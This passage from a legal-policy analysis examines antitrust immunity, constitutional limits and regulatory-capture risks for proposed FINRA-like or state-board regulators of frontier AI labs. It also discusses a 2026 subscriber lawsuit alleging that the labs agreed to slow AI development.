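Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The SEC would have supervised the new body. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) described the proposed body as an independent regulator with input from industry.

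Officials circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In early December 2026, the regulator still appeared to be only a proposal. An executive order could not have created the whole system. Thomas thinks legislation is essential to make membership mandatory, make the rules binding and create an antitrust exception.

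### The capture objection

Critics think a regulator funded by the labs would serve the labs, and they point to FINRA's own record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favoring brokerage firms over investors. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, said its fines are so low that some large firms would rather pay them than spend what compliance requires. Kahn also cites a consulting firm's finding about FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted." In the first year FINRA used the label on nobody, though the consultants identified at least 13 firms that they thought deserved it. (The consultants advise law firms in securities disputes, so they are not entirely neutral.)

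Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to how companies paid credit-rating agencies to rate their own securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They would fund the definition of a safe model only with money from outside the industry, but let the labs pay for shared testing tools. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulation, but not as a substitute for public oversight.

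Thomas would address the objection through the board's design. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, and the federal supervisor would decide which companies have to join, because established labs would otherwise set the membership criteria to suit themselves. The supervisor could also require the regulator to produce a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write one itself if the regulator's response was inadequate.

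These are good safeguards if they last, but FINRA may soon lose one of them, its public majority. Its board has 12 public members and 10 from industry, by Thomas's count. In November, Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reported that FINRA had asked the SEC to let industry members hold a majority. The public majority dates from a 1996 enforcement action against FINRA's predecessor. Bureaucracy Times is a small outlet, so the report should be treated with some caution. If it is right, anyone copying FINRA should write the public majority into the statute, so that the regulator and its supervisor can't remove it by themselves.

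Thomas is less convincing about competition. In April he argued that established labs couldn't use the rules to keep out newcomers as easily as large brokers might, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and compliance adds little. That may be true of a $2 million test, but a requirement that developers be able to withdraw their models would ban competitors from releasing open-weight models at all. Under his July design, companies that deploy open-weight models would follow the supervisor's rules but have no part in the private regulator. This keeps the labs from writing those rules directly, though they would still be the supervisor's most obvious source of advice.

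Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical reasons for starting with voluntary tests, as Hassabis's plan did, but he wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory.

### The constitutional objections

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let private parties help regulate, but it can't give them unsupervised coercive power. The doctrine resembles the active supervision requirement, but it comes from the Constitution, so Congress can't change it by statute.

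The doctrine has already limited how quickly FINRA can act. The Cato Institute describes a case in which FINRA sought to expel a brokerage firm called Alpine through an expedited procedure. At an early stage, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., concluded that FINRA probably couldn't expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits. A brokerage firm can hardly stay in the business without belonging to FINRA, and an AI lab would be just as dependent on a private regulator if it needed that regulator's approval to release models.

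Federal review takes time, and avoiding delay was one of the main reasons for having a private regulator. In an April article, Thomas suggested that minor changes to tests could take effect at once while the supervising agency could still suspend them. But in a July article, he concluded that the doctrine requires government approval before any new rule takes effect.

The Cato Institute would divide the work among several private evaluators, each supervised by an agency that knows its subject, such as cybersecurity or biology. The evaluators could write and run tests quickly, but a federal agency would have to either promptly review any decision to block a model or make that decision itself. This is more complicated than having a single regulator, and labs might look for the most lenient evaluator. But it reserves the slower procedure for blocking decisions, where a mistake would do the most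 damage.

Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that better supervision would not be enough, because FINRA's officials are not appointed in the way the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires for people who exercise significant federal power. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has made this argument in a court brief against FINRA, so he is an advocate in the dispute. His objection still matters because it applies to a feature that Thomas especially values. Thomas points out that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, and he wants a private board that the president can't remove. If the board exercises executive power, that independence may make it unconstitutional.

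### Which antitrust rules apply to a federal body

State-action immunity would not protect a federal AI regulator, because the immunity exists out of respect for the states. Immunity for a private body under federal supervision depends instead on whether Congress meant a later statute to displace the Sherman Act.

Congress can write an express antitrust exemption into a statute, and Thomas recommends that it do so for safety coordination. Otherwise the labs would have to argue that the new statute implies an exemption, which courts don't readily find. In a 1963 case, the New York Stock Exchange had made its members cut their telephone connections to a Texas securities dealer without telling him why. The Supreme Court let him sue under antitrust law. It said that securities law displaces antitrust law only to the extent necessary to make the securities law work. In later cases the Court has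 been more willing to find an exemption where the SEC had power over the conduct and was using it.

Thomas wrote in April that FINRA can coordinate rival firms without antitrust liability because Congress put its structure into a statute. That is broadly right, but the exemption depends on what the statute covers and what the SEC supervises, so a private deal among FINRA's members would not be exempt.

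The voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan may carry the most antitrust risk. The labs would agree with one another to hold back their models for 30 days, without a statute authorizing it. A president's encouragement would not protect them, because the Supreme Court held in a 1940 case about gasoline prices that tacit approval by federal officials gives no immunity. The 2004 act might limit the new body's damages but not the labs'. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article on industry self-regulation, calls antitrust "the central limiting doctrine" for arrangements like this. The labs could reduce the risk if each agreed with the testing body, rather than with its competitors, to submit its models, and remained free to withdraw.

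Thomas suggests another way to start without new legislation. The Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and exempts those agreements from antitrust law. The exemption would cover only what the companies do under the agreement, so the government would have to write the terms carefully.

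A state might also require every model to pass the federal body's tests, including future ones. Federal supervision would not satisfy *Midcal*, which requires supervision by the state itself, so the body would need either a federal exemption covering this use of its tests or a state official who reviews each new test before it becomes binding.

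## What a challenger must prove once immunity is lost

A board that loses its immunity can still win. The challenger has to prove that separate businesses made an agreement and that the agreement restrained trade unreasonably. A private challenger must also show that it was harmed by the loss of competition. Teladoc dropped its suit and Louisiana's appraisers settled before anyone had to prove these things, so the best guide is the FTC's original case against North Carolina's dental board, which went to a full trial.

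### When board members can conspire

The dentists told the Fourth Circuit in 2013 that their board was a single body, so it could not conspire with itself. A company usually can't, because its managers all work for one business. Regardless of the board's form, the court asked whether its members were "separate economic actors." State law required the dentists to keep practicing while they served, so each had a private business that could gain when the whitening kiosks closed. The board's own expert conceded that its decision had a financial aspect. The court also rejected the dentists' argument that they shared a common purpose, because members of any cartel share one.

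The FTC still had to show that the members had agreed. It pointed to several meetings where the board discussed teeth whitening by non-dentists and then voted to act against it, and to years of similar letters. An AI board that adopts a rule by recorded vote would give a challenger much the same evidence.

The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed only the immunity question in 2015, so it has never decided whether members of a state board can conspire with one another. The fullest discussion since then is in the Ninth Circuit's *SmileDirectClub, LLC v. Tippins* (2022), the aligner company's California case. SmileDirectClub alleged that a trade association's letter, not a patient's complaint, had prompted the state's dental board to investigate it. It also alleged that investigators staged disruptive raids on its shops and that, after the company sued, the board began proceedings against its California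 dentist's license.

The trial judge found no active supervision and denied immunity, but still dismissed the antitrust claim because the alleged agreement was "consistent with the Dental Board's regulatory purpose." Under that reasoning, a board without immunity could still avoid antitrust liability because its conduct fit its regulatory purpose. The Ninth Circuit reversed most of the decision. It said that board members can violate the Sherman Act even when acting within their powers, if the harm to competition outweighs the regulatory justification.

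But a seat on the board was not enough to keep someone in the case. SmileDirectClub had sued sixteen individuals but not the board itself. The court kept the dentists in the case because they helped govern the board and its actions matched their own financial interests. It dismissed five non-dentist members because SmileDirectClub had alleged nothing about them except their membership. It kept three other non-dentists: the investigator who allegedly carried out the raids, the executive director who allegedly sent him, and a member of the enforcement committee.

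On an AI board, the lab employees would be the obvious defendants. An academic who attended meetings might be dismissed from the case early, but one who led the committee that drafted the rule might not be, even without a financial stake.

*Tippins* was only a ruling on the complaint. The judges assumed that SmileDirectClub's allegations were true, and the board members had not argued that they were a single entity. Justia's *Jeffrey Sulitzer v. Joseph Tippins* (2022), which summarizes the version the court issued that April, adds that the court did not review the denial of immunity. Davis's *SmileDirect Opposes Dental Board's Attempt to Delay Trial* (2022) reports that in October the two sides were back before the trial judge, disputing whether to delay the case.

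The company also lost its Commerce Clause claim because California's rules did not discriminate against outsiders and the investigation concerned business done in California. An AI startup would probably have some difficulty with a constitutional claim like Teladoc's.

### How courts weigh a restraint

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, usually in three steps. First, the challenger must show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market. The defendants must then show that it has some competitive benefit. If they do, the challenger can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

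The challenger usually has to start by defining the market and showing that the restraint raised prices, reduced choice or slowed innovation across it. This step can be expensive, and cases often end there. A rule that ruins one AI startup may not harm competition if thirty similar companies remain.

Courts can use a shorter version of the rule of reason, called the "quick look," for restraints whose likely harm is obvious to anyone with a rudimentary knowledge of economics. The defendants then have to justify the restraint before any full study of the market. The Fourth Circuit thought the quick look was appropriate for the dentists, who had driven out the cheapest sellers of teeth whitening. The FTC had also found a violation under the full rule of reason, so its case didn't depend on the quick look.

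The dentists' safety defense failed for lack of evidence. They could cite only four anecdotal injuries over several years, from products used more than a million times in two decades. The FTC also found little evidence from the time of the campaign that health concerns had motivated it.

Judge Barbara Keenan agreed that the board should lose but read the record differently. She accepted that safety was a substantial part of the board's motive. The board knew of customers with bleeding or chemically burned gums, and of mall kiosks without running water whose staff worked without gloves. Keenan thought North Carolina could ban whitening by non-dentists for these reasons, but that the state had to make that decision itself.

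Her opinion shows how much depends on who weighs the evidence. The appeals court asked only whether substantial evidence supported the FTC's findings. A jury hearing a private suit on similar facts might side with the dentists, if the judge let it consider safety.

### The limit on safety defenses

The Supreme Court restricted the safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from quoting prices before a client had chosen one of them. The engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, inferior work and endanger the public. The trial judge rejected this argument without deciding whether it was true, according to the opinion on FindLaw.

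MTSU's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a university encyclopedia entry, reports that the Supreme Court upheld the judgment against the society. The Court reasoned that courts applying the rule of reason ask whether a restraint helps or harms competition, not whether competition is good, because Congress settled that question in the Sherman Act. The engineers would have lost even if they were right that lower bids produce weaker bridges, and their remedy was to ask Congress for an exception.

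A group of Indiana dentists made a related argument in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Insurers wanted X-rays with patients' claims to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists agreed not to send them, and said that insurers relying on X-rays would refuse to pay for care that patients needed. The Court unanimously upheld the FTC's order against the group. It treated the claim that better-informed buyers would make dangerous choices as the engineers' argument again, and also thought the dentists had not shown that the danger was real.

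These cases don't rule out every defense based on safety or quality. In 1999 the Supreme Court held that a quick look was not enough to condemn California dentists' restrictions on advertising, because the restrictions might have made the market work better by protecting patients from claims they could not check. The engineers' defense was different because they wanted to protect the public from the market itself.

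This distinction creates a problem for AI safety rules. Someone who buys a boiler wants it not to explode, so a safety standard gives buyers information they would pay for. But the people most at risk from a model that helps design a pathogen are people who never bought it, and the most dangerous customers want that very capability. Preventing harm to outsiders is probably the best argument for regulating frontier models, but it is a weak antitrust defense because it does not improve competition among the companies that sell them.

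A judge who saw convincing evidence of a mass-casualty risk would look hard for a way to uphold the rule, perhaps by treating it as a quality standard. The footnote in *Goldfarb* about the public-service side of professions might help a little, if a court extended it to engineers at AI companies. A board would be unwise to depend on either argument.

### A shared test and a compute ceiling

Suppose the unsupervised, lab-controlled AI board requires every developer to run the same test for dangerous biological capabilities and publish a summary of the results. Each company can still decide when to release its model.

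A challenger would struggle to show much harm unless the test were very expensive. The board could say that the test lets customers and insurers compare models, the opposite of what Indiana's dentists did by withholding X-rays. The challenger's best chance would be to propose a cheaper way to get the same information, such as letting a startup use an equivalent test or share a laboratory's costs. The board would probably win if it already allowed such alternatives.

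If the board also bars any model that scores above a fixed threshold, it excludes products from the market. It could still defend the rule as a technical standard if it had evidence for the threshold and could prove that outsiders had a fair hearing.

Suppose instead that the board forbids anyone to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. The labs on the board have already trained larger models and may keep selling them. This ceiling would stop an entrant from ever matching those products. (Most compute thresholds, by contrast, impose duties only on the biggest developers and spare startups.) A court might well decide that a quick look was enough.

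The labs would say that slower progress gives researchers time to make models safe. That may be true, but it is very close to the engineers' argument that competition itself is dangerous. A challenger could also point to obvious alternatives, such as applying the ceiling to existing models or restricting models by what they can do.

A release delay can have a similar effect even when it applies to everybody. If a startup spends $10 million a month and has nothing else to sell, a 90-day delay costs it about $30 million before it earns anything. An established lab has to wait too, but it can keep selling its previous model, and it doesn't have to compete with the startup's new one during those 90 days. The board could improve its legal position by waiving the delay for any model that passes a test.

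### Who can sue and who pays

A private challenger must have suffered "antitrust injury," meaning a loss that comes from reduced competition. The Supreme Court adopted this requirement in 1977, when owners of bowling alleys complained that a large company had bought failing alleys nearby and kept them open. The owners had lost money, but because of more competition, not less. Likewise, a lab could not sue an AI board for approving a rival's model too easily. A startup that the board kept out of the market could sue, and so could customers who paid more as a result.

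The startup can seek an injunction against the rule by showing only a threatened loss. To recover damages, it has to prove what it would have earned from a product it may never have sold, which is difficult for a new company. The FTC doesn't have to show any private injury.

Who can be sued depends on what the challenger wants:

| Defendant | An order against the rule | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Not in a private federal suit | No, unless it agrees to pay for its members |
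| The board | Yes in an FTC case; usually not in a private one | Probably not |
| Members in their official roles | Yes | No |
| Members personally | Possibly | Open question |
| A lab that took part | Yes | Yes, tripled |

The Constitution generally protects states from private suits in federal court, and a board that counts as an arm of the state shares this protection. The same board can still be treated as private for antitrust immunity, because the two tests come from different sources of law. Private challengers get around the board's protection from suit by suing its members, as Teladoc and SmileDirectClub did.

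The 2015 ruling left open whether board members might be immune from damages. SmileDirectClub asked for money from California's board members. In *Antitrust Actions Against State Regulatory Boards Are Becoming More Common*, Wilson, Watson and Batalden (2022) read *Tippins* to mean that members who are market participants can be personally liable. That is a fair reading of how the *Tippins* court described liability, but the court had not decided whether a separate immunity from damages might apply.

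Board members might claim qualified immunity, which protects many officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. A lab employee on the board could argue that nobody knew how the 2015 ruling applied to AI boards. That argument would be weaker if the state's lawyers had warned the board that it needed supervision. Congress protected local governments and their officials from antitrust damages in 1984, but a statewide board probably doesn't qualify.

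Because federal antitrust law triples damages, a startup that proved it had lost $20 million could recover $60 million, plus its lawyers' fees. Each board member found liable could owe the full amount, and a member who paid it would have no right under federal antitrust law to make the others contribute. The labs might cover their own employees, but an independent academic who had helped draft the rule would depend on the state's promise to pay. A state should therefore put that promise in the statute before it asks anyone to serve.

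A startup would rather collect damages from the labs, but it would have to show that their employees on the board were acting for them when they voted. The plaintiffs in the St. Louis taxi case failed to allege this kind of connection. The obvious evidence would be messages in which a lab told its employee how to vote.

### The suit over the AI slowdown

AI labs can face an antitrust suit over safety even when no state board is involved. On September 18, 2026, four people who subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent all paying subscribers to these services in the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less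 valuable.

Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on a single day. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing down to give safety measures time to improve. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favorably that day. The subscribers argue that consumers lose when the main rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argued that it is dangerous to let private agreements among profit-seeking companies control AI safety.

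The subscribers' case is weakest on the question of agreement. A Section 1 plaintiff must show what the Fourth Circuit, quoting an older case, called "a conscious commitment to a common scheme." Four executives can express the same opinion in public without promising one another anything. Much of what they said also concerned government action, and *Noerr* protects companies that ask for it together. The subscribers say they don't object to such joint requests or to the companies asking for an antitrust exemption.

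Altman wrote in his response that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence." The subscribers can argue that this shows the companies meant to act without waiting for the government, and the companies can reply that he was talking about safety work, which each of them could do alone. Private messages setting out who would delay what would matter far more than either reading.

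If the subscribers proved a promise to hold back better models, it would look like an agreement to restrict output, and the engineers' case would make it hard for the companies to defend on safety grounds. The subscribers would then have to show that they received less for their money, probably by identifying a model or feature that arrived later than it otherwise would have. That would be difficult just six days after the alleged agreement.

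The companies did not immediately comment on the suit, and no court appears to have ruled on it by early December 2026.

### The search for a federal exemption

Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and suggested in his essay that the government could mediate talks between labs or issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described a broader request by AI companies, which had approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

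The case for an exemption begins with the competitive pressure on safety that Thomas described. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that labs could reduce the danger by testing one another's models, sharing accident reports, or agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Fear of antitrust liability might stop the labs from doing so, even if that fear is mistaken. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what the law allows. That year, the federal agencies withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had used since 2000.

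Opponents think the labs want protection from competition. The Trump administration accused them of "moat-digging," and Hanley and Rao (2026) called their request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation.

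Antitrust specialists have mostly been skeptical too. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of experts whether labs that coordinate a slowdown need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that agency guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. The Chamber published the answers without names or a count, so they show the range of opinion better than how many experts held each view.

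One respondent disputed that ordinary antitrust law could already approve a slowdown needed for safety. Approval would mean letting a different kind of benefit offset a loss of competition, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids.

Labs that share test methods or warn each other about accidents probably need reassurance more than a new law. A joint promise to develop models more slowly is different, because the rule of reason has no obvious place for its main benefit. If such a slowdown is worth having, Congress or another public body should authorize it. A guidance letter from the Justice Department would be a poor substitute, because it doesn't stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing for triple damages.

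Congress came closer to acting than one would think from the public debate. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier that year. No exemption appears to have become law by early December.

### Why labs might turn to a state

A state can't waive federal antitrust law, but under *Parker* its legislature or a properly supervised board could impose a 90-day release delay without asking Congress or the FTC. The labs may lobby for a delay of either kind.

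A state rule would also help labs that want to slow down because, unlike an exemption for voluntary talks, it would bind companies that refused to join, at least when they sold in that state. A rule in a state as large as California might set the pace for the whole country.

Without active supervision, a board that the labs asked for and staffed would leave them worse off than if they had done nothing, though they might therefore be tempted to seek one. A startup suing the members of such a board would have a recorded vote by its competitors' employees for a rule that outsiders had to obey, whereas the subscribers in California have to infer an agreement from an essay and some social media posts.

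Even with state supervision, the labs would not be immune if the same employees separately agreed to delay models abroad or hold back a line of research.
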